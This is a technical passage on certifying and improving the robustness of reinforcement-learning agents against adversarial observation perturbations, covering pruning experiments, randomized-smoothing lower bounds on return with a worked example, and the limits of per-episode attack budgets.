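Pedley and colleagues pruned agents for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah during training, with five runs per setting, and compared them with unpruned agents trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the weights for the first two robots, and 50 to 70 per cent for HalfCheetah, raised scores under attack by 10 to 60 per cent, with little or no loss in scores without attacks. So the unpruned agents could have been more robust with little loss of nominal return. Pedley and colleagues chose the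 best pruning level from the same results, which inflates the gains somewhat, and they did not test the agents against trained attackers.

The argument that robustness reduces nominal return only slightly depends on a lower limit on return, which is rarely available. Zhang and colleagues note that a certificate for each action seldom gives one for the total reward, because the dynamics of most tasks are too complex. Another approach adds random noise to every observation before the agent acts. A small shift by the attacker then changes the probabilities of what the agent sees only slightly, so the agent's average return can't change much either. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this method to risk-averse agents.

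Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the attacker may shift the coordinates of the first observation by a total of ε. The total variation distance between the original and shifted readings is then at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ and ε are both 0.05, this is 0.38. An agent whose returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 90 with the noise is therefore sure of at least 52 on average. If ε doubles, the guarantee drops to about 22, and at four times the shift it is gone.

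In experiments that included a lunar lander and a machine replacement problem, training agents to be more risk-averse raised the guaranteed return at first, then lowered it because the agents became too cautious. But these guarantees limit the total perturbation over a whole episode, and the proof assumes that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. An attacker who can shift every observation by 0.05 can apply a total shift of 25 over 500 steps, far more than these guarantees can cover. For that attacker, the certified frames of Pong and Freeway remain much stronger evidence.
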